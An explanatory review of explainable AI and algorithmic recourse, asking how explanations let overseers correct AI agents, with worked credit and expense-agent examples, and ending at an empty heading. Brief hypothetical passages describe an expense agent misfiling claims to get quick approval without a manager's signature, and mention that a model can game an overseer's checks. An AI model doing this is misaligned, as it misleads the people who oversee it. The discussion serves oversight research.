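# Explanations that let people correct an AI system's goals and errors

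## What it means for an explanation to let someone correct a system

Explainable AI is research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. The explanations range from a one-sentence reason for refusing a loan to a map of which internal parts of a model were active when it produced an answer. Researchers have mostly judged explanations by whether people understand them or whether they match what the system did. They have less often studied whether the person who reads an explanation can then change anything.

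An agent here means an AI system, usually built on a language model, that plans and takes a series of actions toward a goal someone gave it. Suppose Dana comes back from a conference and gives her receipts to an agent that files expense claims. The agent files a client dinner as a travel meal, a category with a low limit, so Dana gets half her money back.

An employee asks an expense agent why it filed her client dinner as a travel meal. If the agent replies that it compared the receipt with company policy and her earlier claims and picked the best match with high confidence, that may be true, and she may well feel informed, but she can't use it to correct the claim. A more useful reply would be that the agent treats every restaurant receipt dated during a trip as a travel meal, that she can edit the claim until Friday, and that adding the client's name will move it to client entertainment.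 She then knows what to change and where. She may also notice that the same rule will misfile her next client dinner on a trip, and that editing this claim won't change the rule.

Interviews also show the gap between feeling informed and being able to act. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) showed nine doctors and five teachers a non-interactive mock-up of an AI recommendation system and asked what they would do with the information on the screen. The answers yielded 12 kinds of information and 60 actions, some of them purely mental. One doctor, pressed to name an action, said he or she would trust the application more, and added, "I know that's not an active verb." The paper counts this as a "mental state action". That is reasonable in a catalogue of what people say they would do with information, but it won't serve as a standard for correction,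 because a doctor who becomes more confident in a wrong dose is worse off than one whose confidence doesn't change.

Dana is an overseer of her agent, meaning she has the authority to change or stop it. The finance team that runs it and the company that built it are also overseers, though they can change different parts. Dana can edit a claim, the finance team can rewrite the filing rules, and only that company can retrain the model. By contrast, a contractor whose invoice is rejected by an automated screening system is a decision subject, someone who is affected by the decision but has no direct control over the system.

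The kind of mistake the agent made also matters. If it was trying to file accurately but misread the receipt, it made an execution error, because it had the right goal but carried it out wrongly. If it chose travel meals because they go through without a manager's signature, it made a goal error, because it was pursuing quick approval instead of what the person wanted. The claim form looks identical in both cases, and retyping the category corrects the form but not the goal error. Vague instructions make goal errors more likely. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026), a paper on the interfaces of AI agents, observes that many agents never ask users to specify their goals after the initial prompt, even when it lacks detail, and that poor execution follows.

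### From explanation to correction

Getting from an explanation to a correction takes four steps:

1. Notice the error.
2. Find its cause.
3. Make a change that is available to you.
4. See the change hold.

This division into steps organizes the material and is not an established taxonomy. An explanation can help a person with one step and still leave them stuck at another.

Noticing an error is hard because someone has to look for it. ChatGPT's agent mode displays each action as it happens, but *Less Interaction But More Explanation* points out that there are too many for users to review, which may make them less inclined to oversee the agent at all. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez (2026) proposes to grade explanations directly on this step, by whether an expert who reads them catches mistakes rather than by user satisfaction. In his example, a doctor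 learns that a model linked a patient's fatigue to iron deficiency because the condition is common at that age, but she knows that this patient belongs to a group in which the assumption fails. The explanation works because it lets her check the model's assumption against knowledge the model lacked.

Finding the cause depends on having a faithful explanation, one that names what actually produced the behaviour. If Dana's agent attributes its behaviour to a blurry receipt when the real cause was its preference for quick approval, she will rescan the receipt and leave that preference uncorrected.

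Dana also needs something she can change. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening in it, where an intervention may be as small as correcting one output or as large as retraining the model. It stresses that intervening takes both the understanding to see that action is needed and the control to carry it out. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) is stricter, requiring an effective overseer to have causal power over the system, epistemic access to it, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An explanation provides epistemic access and, at best, shows the overseer how to use whatever causal power she already has. People overseeing AI agents often have little. According to *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, many agents offer no way to intervene during a task. *Navigation Alone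 Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that when agents operate web pages for people, an action often changes the page before the user can inspect the result. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. Dana would be in this position, on a small scale, if she had to sign for claims she couldn't edit.

Whether a change holds depends partly on where someone made it. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report fixes only that report, while a developer who retrains the system may fix the next thousand. Barez proposes a design that would give the doctor's objection this larger effect. Software turns the objection into a hypothesis about the model's internals, locates the faulty part, picks an editing method, alters the model permanently and then tests for side effects. The design is still a research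 agenda, and one of its own examples shows that a lasting change can be wrong. A patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight, the model suggests a lung infection, and the proposed correction steers it toward jet lag as the more probable diagnosis. But breathlessness after a long flight is a well-known warning sign of a blood clot in the lungs, so a permanent edit in favour of jet lag would make the model worse for every later patient like this one.

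### Recourse, and who has to change

The most developed work on explanations people can act on grew out of decisions like loan refusals rather than AI agents. In 2017, European lawyers were arguing over whether the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and how anyone could honour that right when the algorithms were so opaque. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued that an institution could leave out the algorithm's inner workings and give a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change in the facts that would have changed the result. In their example, an applicant who earns £30,000 is denied a loan and learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. They intended such explanations to help the person understand the decision, provide grounds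 for contesting it, and show what to change for a better result next time, as long as the current model stays in use.

Computer scientists built the field of algorithmic recourse on the last of these aims. Algorithmic recourse is advice telling people subject to a decision what to change about their situation to get a different outcome later. In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) introduce it with the example of a software engineer whose mortgage application a bank rejects. She asks why she was rejected and what she can do to get the loan in future. They note that unless the bank relaxes its policy, she is the one who must make the effort. One of the definitions they collect refers to getting a desired outcome from a "fixed model".

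In recourse, people change to suit the model, whereas oversight lets them change the model to suit them. Dana, for example, does not want advice on how to eat dinners that are easier to classify. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) still follows the usual definition of recourse as working out what changes an individual should make. One exception, *Online Algorithmic Recourse by Collective Action* (2021), considers systems that keep updating on data from the people they judge. It gives preliminary evidence that people who coordinate their changes can shift the model itself, though they still have to do so by changing their own data.

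Recourse research is still useful for oversight because its difficult questions also apply when the roles are reversed. The first is whether the person can carry out the advised change, which depends on income and time for an applicant and on permissions and skill for an overseer. The second is whether the change will still work later, since a bank's new model can void the applicant's effort and a developer's update can undo the overseer's fix. The third is whether a measurement can be satisfied without changing what it stands for. Applicants can game a model this way, and a model can come to game an overseer's checks. The comparison is imperfect because an agent makes many choices in a row. *Recourse for reclamation* (2024) notes that researchers have historically studied recourse in one-shot settings such as lending and hiring.

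### Actionable interpretability

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks have proposed a similar requirement. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) call interpretability work actionable if its insights about a model inform or guide actions toward a goal outside interpretability itself. By actions they mean decisions that people would not have made without the insight.

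They grade such work on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely someone has specified the action, from a remark that the findings "could inform safety research" to an exact specification. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. In the expense office, the observation that the agent sometimes confuses meal categories scores low on both. "Delete the rule about restaurant receipts during trips" is concrete. It becomes validated when someone deletes the rule, reruns last year's claims, and finds that the client dinners are now in the right category and the hotel breakfasts still are.

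Orgad and colleagues also want interpretability methods to compete with simpler alternatives, such as rewording the prompt or training the model a little more. They cite the AxBench benchmark, on which these alternatives often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. Dana can apply the same test. If typing "client dinners count as entertainment" fixes the problem just as well without an explanation, the explanation contributed nothing to the correction.

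They do not require every paper to be actionable, and they concede that exploratory work has value. For example, an early account of certain model layers as a kind of memory recommended no specific action, but it pointed later researchers toward methods for editing what a model has stored. Their definition of "actionable" also covers more than correcting the system. It includes better-calibrated trust and a user's decision to override an output, so an explanation can be actionable even if the system doesn't change.

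### Instructions or understanding

*The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020) makes the moral case for recourse, the ability to get an unfavourable decision reversed. This case bears on whether an institution that can give a person only one explanation should give the one she can act on. People plan years ahead, and their plans depend on decisions that others make. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a job, and the job to support a family. If the loan can be refused with no explanation and no way to reverse the refusal, she has little reason to begin. One successful reversal is not enough, because she needs to know beforehand that she could put things right if they went wrong. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls goods of this kind robust. Friendship is an example. A friend favours you now and would also favour you in other circumstances,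 which makes friendship worth more than a series of favours. On this argument, recourse is a robust good for anyone who lives under algorithms and bureaucracies. A parallel Kantian argument appeals to dignity, which rests on the capacity to set one's own ends and direct one's own life.

Their notion of recourse is broader than self-improvement. Someone refused on the basis of accurate data needs to know what to change, while someone refused because of an error in the record needs a way to appeal. They want every refusal to come with instructions for both. Alfano (2023), in a summary also titled *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme for detecting welfare fraud that made nearly half a million false accusations. Its victims had no shortcomings to address and needed someone to fix the record.

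Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also recognize that recourse can be cruel. Offering someone a hopelessly difficult way out implies that she has only herself to blame for not taking it, so they propose a limit on how much recourse can demand, above which the institution admits that it is probably not feasible. They also consider the worry that recourse gives disadvantaged people more work and distracts from the causes of their insecurity. They reply that society can provide recourse and address those causes too, and that recourse already exists for people who can pay a lawyer to get a parking ticket dismissed. That is a good argument for distributing recourse better, but it doesn't establish that recourse should take priority over other kinds of explanation.

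Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, reject the view of recourse as an ethical "gold standard". In their central example, a bank's model refuses a loan to a 65-year-old, mostly because of age. The loan would have been approved if the applicant had been five to ten years younger, or had $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. Only the explanation about debt and income is usable as advice, but it conceals the main reason for the refusal and moves responsibility for the outcome from the bank to the applicant. Their second example is a fire that spreads through an apartment block because the developer used illegal, flammable materials. To offer recourse, the landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept no books or furniture along the walls and had installed fountains there instead.

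Advice also rests on unstated assumptions. Telling a teacher that she would have got the loan if she were an engineer assumes that she can afford to retrain and that someone will hire her. One decision may have thousands of possible counterfactuals, so whoever chooses which to present can pick the one that suits them.

For Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, understanding a decision means being able to answer what-if questions about it and grasping the core factors behind it rather than true but peripheral ones. They compare this to learning the rules of a game instead of being told a single move. Someone who knows the rules can handle a position nobody foresaw, see which options are closed and plan around them, and recognise when the rules themselves are unfair. The applicant in the age case needs to recognise an unfair rule. Her record is accurate, so an appeal against faulty data would fail, but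 the criterion is wrong. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano leave faulty criteria to audits by panels of stakeholders and experts, which may work but gives the applicant herself no grounds for a complaint.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh admit that they have no method for producing such explanations, and that counterfactuals may turn out to be the wrong tool. They also accept giving people advice, provided that the main reason always comes with it and the advice is called a recommendation. This narrows the dispute to their claim that the main reason takes priority over advice. For oversight, that claim seems right, for a reason they don't emphasize. The statement about age is the valuable one for anyone who can alter the bank's model, because it identifies what to fix, while the statement about debt gives that person nothing to do. The statement about age is useless only if we assume that the applicant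 is what has to change.

Understanding a problem with a system is not enough to correct it. Even if Dana understands that her agent favours quick approval over accuracy, she still needs a setting to change, an instruction that the agent will follow, or someone at the developer who answers her email.

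## How recourse recommendations are computed and what makes them usable

Recourse researchers treat the search for something a person can change as an optimisation problem. Out of all the changes open to a rejected applicant, a program looks for the cheapest one that would get her accepted. If x is her current record and x′ is a changed one, the problem is:

minimise c(x, x′), subject to the model accepting x′

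Here c is the cost of changing x into x′. In the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed, c is a distance between the two records.

Suppose a lender scores applicants on income and credit utilisation, the percentage of their credit limit that they are using. The score is 0.05 times income in thousands of dollars, minus 0.04 times utilisation, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 1. Omar earns $40,000 and uses 50% of his limit, so he scores 2 − 2 = 0. He could reach 1 by earning $20,000 more or by cutting his utilisation by 25 percentage points. If each extra $1,000 of income takes him 1 unit of effort and each point cut from utilisation takes 0.5, the raise takes 20 units and the debt reduction 12.5, so the program recommends cutting his utilisation to 25%. A mix of the two would take more effort than cutting utilisation alone, because a unit of effort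 adds 0.08 to his score through utilisation and only 0.05 through income.

The advice depends heavily on the figure of 0.5. If Omar relies on his credit card for living expenses, lowering utilisation by a point might take him 1 unit of effort, and the raise would then be the easier option. The lender's data doesn't show which figure is right for him.

### What a person is able to change

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, added a restriction that a distance measure lacks. For models that add up weighted features, as Omar's lender does, they write the problem as:

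minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

The action a is a list of changes to the person's features, f is the model, +1 means approval, and A(x) is the set of actions feasible for someone with record x. Age is immutable, so no action in A(x) changes it. Some features can change in only one direction, such as whether an applicant has a PhD, which can be earned but not lost. Others, such as the number of credit cards, can change only by whole numbers.

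They solve the problem with integer programming, a method for optimising over whole-number and yes-or-no choices. In their experiments, it took under a tenth of a second to find the easiest action that would work or prove that none would. The proof is useful because a search that finds nothing may have missed an action that works. For example, an applicant to Omar's lender who earns $15,000 and can't earn more would score 0.75 even with a utilisation of zero, so the lender can truthfully tell her that she has no way to get this loan.

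Ustun and colleagues measure the cost of an action in population percentiles, so that a change in dollars can be compared with a change in the number of credit cards. If the lowest-cost action has a cost of 0.25, the applicant has to move at least one feature by 25 percentiles. Unless an expert supplies better weights, this measure treats a one-percentile change in income as equally hard as a one-percentile change in debt. The program can also produce a list of low-cost actions that change different features, which they call a flipset. In one hypothetical flipset, an applicant could go from five credit cards to three, cut her debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings and a retirement account.

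Running the calculation for a whole population shows how hard it is for people to change a model's decisions. Using data on about 30,000 credit card holders, Ustun and colleagues varied a routine training setting that makes a model rely on fewer features. Accuracy barely changed, but the median cost of recourse (a measure of how difficult the required changes are) rose from 0.20 to 0.39, and some people lost any route to approval because the model used a feature recording whether they had ever defaulted. Replacing it with a feature for recent defaults would give those people a route, though only the lender can make that change. When the researchers trained another model without applicants under 35, the median cost for young adults was 0.66, compared with 0.14 when the training data included them.

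One of their flipsets also shows how much the advice depends on A(x). They treated every feature except age and number of dependents as changeable, and the advice for a 28-year-old included raising the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late from zero to one. No sensible adviser would recommend that, even though the model would accept the resulting record.

### Actions with side effects

Omar's income can also affect his card utilisation. Suppose he puts part of any raise toward his card, so that each extra $1,000 of income lowers his utilisation by one point. Each extra $1,000 then adds 0.05 to his score directly and 0.04 through the lower utilisation. He needs about $11,100 more income rather than $20,000, at a cost of 11.1 units, so the raise becomes better advice than the debt reduction.

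Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, handle such effects with a structural causal model. This is a set of equations, one for each variable, that give the variable's value in terms of its causes and a remainder for everything unmeasured. Their notation for an action is the do-operator. Writing do(income := 60) replaces the equation for income with the value 60 and leaves the other equations alone, so the change carries through to whatever income affects. Causal recourse is then the problem:

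minimise cost(A; x), subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x), where x′ is the record that results from doing A

The model is h. The action must be feasible, and the resulting record must be plausible. Unlike in the earlier version, x′ now includes the side effects.

In their example, an applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The model approves her if her salary plus five times her balance reaches $225,000, and people in her position save 30% of their salary. Working out the effect of a $10,000 raise takes three steps:

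1. Abduction: infer the unmeasured part of her situation. Thirty percent of her salary is $22,500, so the other $2,500 of her balance came from elsewhere.
2. Action: set her salary to $85,000.
3. Prediction: recompute her balance as 30% of $85,000 plus the same $2,500, which makes $28,000.

Her total is $85,000 + $140,000 = $225,000, exactly enough. A method that ignored the link would have recommended adding $5,000 to her balance, which takes about twice the effort by the paper's measure. Ignoring side effects can also produce advice that fails. If a farmer moves a rice paddy uphill because the model predicts higher yields at higher altitudes, the paddy also gets colder, and the predicted yield may not improve.

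The causal version separates whether a feature can change from whether a person can act on it directly, two questions that earlier work had merged. A credit score and a bank balance can both change, for example, but a person can act directly only on the bank balance. An action can also either override a variable's usual causes or add to them. If someone borrows from family to increase her savings, the loan normally adds to what she already saves from her salary.

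Karimi and colleagues tested the method on German credit data. For one 32-year-old man, the older approach's advice amounted to waiting six years, while theirs was to wait one year and borrow $800 less. Across 50 rejected applicants, the older advice required on average 39% more effort for one type of model and 65% more for another. They prove that causal advice can't require more effort if the equations are right, so this direction was expected. They estimated the equations by fitting straight lines to the data, so the size of the difference depends on how accurate those lines are.

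How good the equations must be is the subject of *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), by Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues. They prove that when an action affects other features, nobody can in general guarantee recourse without knowing the true equations, however much data they collect. Two sets of equations can agree on every observation and every experiment and still disagree about what would happen to one particular person. They therefore ask for an action that will probably work:

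minimise cost(a), subject to E[h(X(a))] ≥ threshold(a)

X(a) is the range of records the person might end up with after doing a, and the left-hand side is the average approval probability over that range. The threshold is 0.5 plus a safety margin that grows with the uncertainty. A wider margin makes the advice more reliable but usually requires more of the applicant. Even this version requires knowing which features affect which.

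### Asking people about their own constraints

An action that is feasible for people in general may be impossible for a particular person. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) give each person their own set of feasible actions and cost function. Hard constraints rule out changes to some features, as when someone with young children can't work more hours. Soft constraints record which of the remaining changes would be harder. Since no dataset contains this information, they propose asking people for it before computing advice. People would mark what they can't change, and could then rank the other changes or score their difficulty.

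Hard constraints substantially reduced how often the recommendations would overturn the decision and how realistic the resulting profiles were. Soft constraints had a smaller effect, but the method still sometimes recommended changing the features people least wanted to change. Some of this drop was not a real loss, because the earlier successes had included advice that people could never follow.

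Budde and colleagues also found that leaving these constraints out can hide differences between social groups in how costly and realistic the advice is.

A survey by Karimi and colleagues found that the vast majority of recourse methods produced a profile the model would accept, without working out which actions would lead there. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) made methods easier to compare by putting 27 of them into one testing framework. Such a framework can check whether a recommendation would flip a model's decision, but finding out whether people plan well with it requires human participants.

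### What people do with the advice

*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reports three experiments on this question. Online participants played career counsellors advising students whose internship applications had failed. Each student had zero to five stars in four skills, and each course added a star. Participants chose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable, aiming to get the student accepted as soon as possible. The students were struggling to pay rent, so a delay could force them out of college.

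The participants also saw an explanation of the rejection. A counterfactual gave one set of star ratings that would have succeeded. Reason codes, similar to those US lenders already use, listed the three most important skills in order. Neither took account of the timetable. In some tasks the timetable suited the explanation, and in others following the explanation directly took three semesters even though a two-semester plan existed. The table shows the results in pairs, with the figure for reason codes second.

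| Compared with reason codes | Participants | Successful reapplications | Semesters needed when the timetable conflicted | Preferred it to reason codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 100 | 78.5% vs 77.2% | 2.90 vs 2.47 | 74% |
| Bar chart of each skill's importance | 100 | 81.0% vs 79.2% | 2.62 vs 2.52 | 76% |
| Two counterfactuals | 102 | 88.1% vs 72.3% | 2.95 vs 2.36 | 75% |

A single counterfactual did not significantly improve the success rate, and it led to slower plans when the timetable conflicted with the advice. Successful plans then averaged 2.90 semesters. Since every successful plan took two or three semesters, roughly nine in ten took three, compared with about half under reason codes. The effect was large (r = 0.61, where 0.5 conventionally counts as large). The disadvantage was smaller for the bar chart (r = 0.27) and larger for two counterfactuals (r = 0.75).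 When the timetable suited the advice, a single counterfactual led to slightly faster plans, averaging 2.00 semesters compared with 2.08.

The participants' comments suggest why. Most people given a counterfactual copied it, while many given reason codes noticed that the top skill was only available late and took courses in the next skill instead. This partly supports Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's view that people who know the main factors can handle situations nobody foresaw. Yet three-quarters of participants preferred the counterfactual, often because it gave exact numbers.

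The benefit of showing two counterfactuals is harder to judge. They raised the success rate by almost 16 percentage points, and when one of them fitted the timetable, participants tended to pick it and finished sooner than with reason codes (2.13 semesters against 2.34). The semester averages cover only successful plans. A student who fears a second rejection more than a semester's delay might therefore reasonably choose the two counterfactuals. No experiment combined them with reason codes, though that seems the obvious thing to try.

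Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that they used synthetic data, a simple model and participants who were not facing rejection themselves. They argue that the experiments still prove that counterfactuals can fail, and that real life contains more unknown circumstances than a course timetable. That seems right, but it doesn't show that reason codes will do well elsewhere. The reason codes in these experiments came from the model's exact weights and named skills that any student could improve. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) examined explanations for people whom a model denies credit. These explanations highlight up to four features, the number US guidance recommends. Standard methods for choosing the features could highlight uninformative or misleading ones, and some people had no route to approval whatever the explanation highlighted.

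### Measuring actionability

Researchers have often relied on their own intuition about which explanations people can act on. Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, replace it with a questionnaire. They call an explanation actionable if people can use it to identify actions that would change the decision. Recipients rate whether the information:

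- is clear
- gives the reasons for the decision
- fits their circumstances
- is socially appropriate
- lets them correct misunderstandings about their situation
- points to at least one feasible action
- lets them break an action into steps

The researchers tested the questionnaire with 165 online participants in two studies, using scenarios about loans and about employees who might resign. One group compared pairs of explanations and judged which was more actionable. They ranked directive explanations, which recommend specific actions, above counterfactuals, and counterfactuals above examples of typical cases. The group using the questionnaire gave broadly similar results, but its answers distinguished directives from counterfactuals on only two of the seven questions for loans and one for employees. In both settings, directives scored higher on breaking an action into steps.

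Singh and colleagues say they measured perceived actionability, since nobody had to carry out the advice. This matters because participants in the career-counsellor experiments preferred the explanations that led to slower plans, and might well have rated the same explanations higher on a questionnaire about how useful the advice seemed.

The interviews with doctors and teachers by Mansi and colleagues suggest a test closer to behaviour, in which designers write down which action they expect each piece of information to prompt and then check whether users take it. In their example, the designers of a child-welfare system expect a risk score to change which cases workers investigate, but workers may instead want to discuss the case with a colleague. The test has to distinguish between kinds of action, because the researchers coded 2,190 mental actions in the interviews, such as recognising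 an option, but only 200 interactions with the system and 270 actions outside it. The interviews also show that a route to correction can be too slow. One doctor wanted an answer to a medical query within 20 minutes, and a teacher said she would lose faith in a system that took a semester to update a prediction.

### The overseer's version of the problem

Dana, whose agent files client dinners as travel meals, faces a similar choice to Omar's, except that she can change the system. By analogy with the probabilistic version of recourse, her problem is:

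minimise cost(a), subject to P(intended behaviour | do(a)) ≥ p, where a is an intervention she has permission to make

Suppose she wants to be at least 85% sure that no client dinner goes into the wrong category next month. She can reword her instruction, add a step to the agent's plan that checks each guest against the client list, or revoke its permission to submit claims and submit them herself. The costs and success rates below are invented.

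| Intervention | Dana's time | Success if the agent misunderstands the rule | Success if it favours quick approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the instruction | 1 minute | 70% | 20% |
| Edit the plan | 6 minutes | 90% | 50% |
| Revoke the permission | 40 minutes | 98% | 98% |

If the agent misunderstands the rule, Dana should edit the plan. If it favours quick approval, only revoking the permission is reliable enough. If she can't tell which is true and considers them equally likely, editing the plan has a 70% chance of working, which is too low, so she has to revoke the permission. A faithful explanation that identifies a misunderstanding therefore saves her 34 minutes, because she can edit the plan instead.

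The distinction between adding to a variable's causes and overriding them applies here too. A new instruction adds an influence to whatever made the agent choose travel meals. Revoking the permission stops the agent from submitting a claim regardless of its other influences, so the success rate is the same in both columns.

Dana can also try a fix just to see whether it works, which Omar can't easily do with a raise. If she knows that the agent misunderstands the rule, she can try rewording first and edit the plan only if that fails, which takes 2.8 minutes on average. But she has to notice the failure before the claim goes through.

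This is only an analogy, and the table is not a procedure, because Dana doesn't know in advance how much trouble an intervention will cause or how often it will work. She can easily count her own minutes, but an extra step in the plan might disrupt the filing of hotel bills, and she would find out only later. Omar's lender can run its model on a changed record and see the result. Dana would have to test each intervention on many similar claims, and the developer might update the model before she finished.

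Dana's possible actions are also open-ended because she can type any sentence, so an eleventh rewording might work even if ten have failed. By contrast, Ustun and colleagues can prove that an applicant has no recourse because their program covers every permitted action.

The hardest part to carry over is the condition that the intervention must satisfy. The lender has written down what counts as approval, and a computer can check it, but nobody has written down everything Dana intends. For example, she might have dinner with a client who is also an old friend, with both their partners there and some of the evening spent on business. She may not know how she wants that claim filed until she sees what the agent did with it.

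## Whether a correction survives model updates and imperfect execution

The lender in the credit example advised Omar to cut his card utilisation from 50% to 25%, which would bring his score to exactly 1, the lowest score the lender approves. Paying off that much debt may take him a year. If the lender retrains its model in the meantime and the weight on utilisation rises from 0.04 to 0.045, his new score will be 2 − 1.125 = 0.875, and the lender will reject him again even though he followed its advice.

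Any method that looks for the smallest change has this weakness, because that change stops right at the line between rejection and approval. The line can move when the lender gets new data, corrects old data, or switches to an equally accurate model. Omar can also miss his target, or his circumstances can change. Where places are limited, other applicants can raise the threshold for approval.

### Retraining

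Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, measured how often advice stops working after a model is retrained. They trained a model on one dataset and computed advice for the people it rejected. Then they trained a second model of the same type, with the same settings, on data from a later year or another country, or on a corrected version of the original data. They counted how many of the recommended profiles the second model would reject.

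The share of advice that failed after a model update ranged from none to all. One comparison used bail records from 1978 and 1980. With logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, the two models were 94% and 95% accurate, yet the second rejected 98% of the profiles recommended by the method of Wachter and colleagues and 97% of those from the method of Ustun and colleagues. With boosted decision trees on the same records, less than 1% of the advice failed. When the data changed from students in Jordan to students in Kuwait, at least 30% of the advice failed in every case where a method produced any, though each group had fewer than 130 students. Advice that accounted for how changing one feature affects others was no more reliable. After the German credit data were corrected, none of this advice failed with logistic regression, but 96% failed with a random forest.

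A lender therefore can't assume its advice will last just because its model is accurate. But it could run this test itself by checking how much of last year's advice would still work under this year's model.

Rawal and colleagues also prove that advice requiring smaller changes is more likely to fail, assuming that the model's decision boundary moves at random with no preferred direction. This is a problem for the field because it defines good advice as advice that requires only small changes.

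### Planning for the worst update

The obvious remedy is to aim past the line. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, choose the distance by imagining an opponent who picks the most damaging update:

min over x′ of max over δ ∈ Δ of: ℓ(Mδ(x′), 1) + λ c(x, x′)

Here δ is a change to the model's weights, Δ is the set of changes considered plausible, and Mδ is the model after the change. The loss ℓ is large when Mδ is far from approving the new record x′, and λ sets the weight of the applicant's cost relative to this loss. The program starts from Omar's current record and finds the change in Δ that most harms the current advice. It then adjusts the advice to reduce that harm, and repeats both steps until the advice stops changing.

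Suppose the lender thinks the weight on utilisation might rise as high as 0.045. Omar then has to cut his utilisation by 27.8 points, to 22.2% instead of 25%, and his cost rises from 12.5 to 13.9. If the weight on income might also fall from 0.05 to 0.045, he has to cut utilisation by 32.2 points, at a cost of 16.1. His cost depends on what Δ includes, and someone has to decide that before knowing how the model will change.

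The table shows how much advice survived three real changes in the data when the models were logistic regressions. Average costs are in brackets and can be compared only within a row.

| Change of data | Wachter and colleagues | Ustun and colleagues | Worst-case method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding errors corrected (German credit) | 54% (1.02) | 53% (0.85) | 94% (3.13) |
| Passage of time (small-business loans) | 31% (3.57) | 16% (1.50) | 98% (3.14) |
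| Different school (Portuguese students) | 29% (8.37) | 43% (5.29) | 67% (10.88) |

The improvement is large, but the advice also takes much more effort to follow than advice from the least demanding method in each row. A third of the advice designed for the worst case still failed in the move between schools. When Upadhyay and colleagues increased the shift in further tests on synthetic data, advice from every method failed more often, though the failure rate rose more slowly for theirs. Their method protects only against the cases included in Δ.

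### Equally accurate models

Many different models may fit the same data about equally well but give different predictions for particular people. Researchers call such a collection a Rashomon set. Routine retraining may replace one member of the set with another, so a model can change even if the world has not. The method in *ElliCE* (2026) computes advice that holds for every model in an approximation of this set.

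Advice that survives model updates can be harder for some groups to follow than for others. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, more robust advice must send people to regions where approvals more heavily outweigh rejections in the data. These regions mostly reflect how the majority lives. In hiring, for instance, robust advice may favour a formal degree over teaching oneself. In tests on 36 datasets used in fairness research, advice that survived more updates tended to come with larger gaps between groups in the burden of following it. Some methods kept pushing people further after the advice had stopped becoming more robust.

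Ganesh and colleagues propose that the institution train several equally good models and deploy the one that honours the most advice still outstanding. If one randomly chosen model would honour Omar's advice with probability p, the chance that at least one of k models would is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 50%, the chance with four models is 94%. Developers usually train several models before choosing one anyway, so the extra effort is modest.

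That guarantee covers one person at a time, but the lender must use one model for everyone, and a model that suits Omar may not suit his neighbour. In the experiments, choosing among 10 or 100 models helped most when around half the advice would have survived anyway, and hardly at all when almost none would have. The guarantee also protects Omar only at this lender, while a bigger debt reduction might help him with other lenders too.

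Still, the lender knows what it advised and controls the update, while Omar has no control over it. The lender could also put its offer in writing and honour it for a year regardless of the new model's recommendation, though it would then make a few loans that the new model rates as too risky. This would fit Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's view that people should be able to plan around recourse.

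### Advice carried out roughly

Omar may also end up at 27% because his car broke down, or at 23% because he got a bonus. Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, let applicants choose how much risk of failure to accept from such slippage. They treat the difference between the advice and what the person does as random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. The chance of failure is then approximately:

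1 − Φ( f(x′) / (σ‖∇f(x′)‖) )

The numerator f(x′) is how far the advised record scores above the line. In the denominator, σ is the typical size of the slippage and ‖∇f(x′)‖ is how steeply the score changes with it. Φ converts the ratio into a probability. Advice exactly on the line has a ratio of 0, so it fails half the time.

Suppose Omar's income is steady and his utilisation varies around his target with a standard deviation of 4 points. To reduce his risk of failure from 50% to 35%, he should aim for a cut of 26.5 points, at a cost of 13.3. A 10% risk requires a cut of 30.1 points, at a cost of 15.1, and a 1% risk requires 34.3 points, at a cost of 17.2. Each percentage point of risk removed adds more to the cost than the one before.

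The same trade-off appeared on data from the 1994 US census. With logistic regression, the changes recommended by the method of Wachter and colleagues averaged 0.62 in size and failed 46% of the time. The new method, set to accept a 35% risk of failure, recommended changes that averaged 1.56 and failed 34% of the time. The worst-case method's changes averaged 3.56 and practically never failed. Someone who can apply twice might reasonably prefer the new method, which recommends smaller changes than the worst-case method because it accepts a higher risk of failure.

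These experiments used simulated noise, and people may stray from advice differently in practice. Bell-shaped noise makes Omar as likely to overshoot as to fall short. If people who pay down debt mostly fall short, advice that aims exactly for the line will fail far more than half the time, and the margins above will be too small.

### Delay and competition

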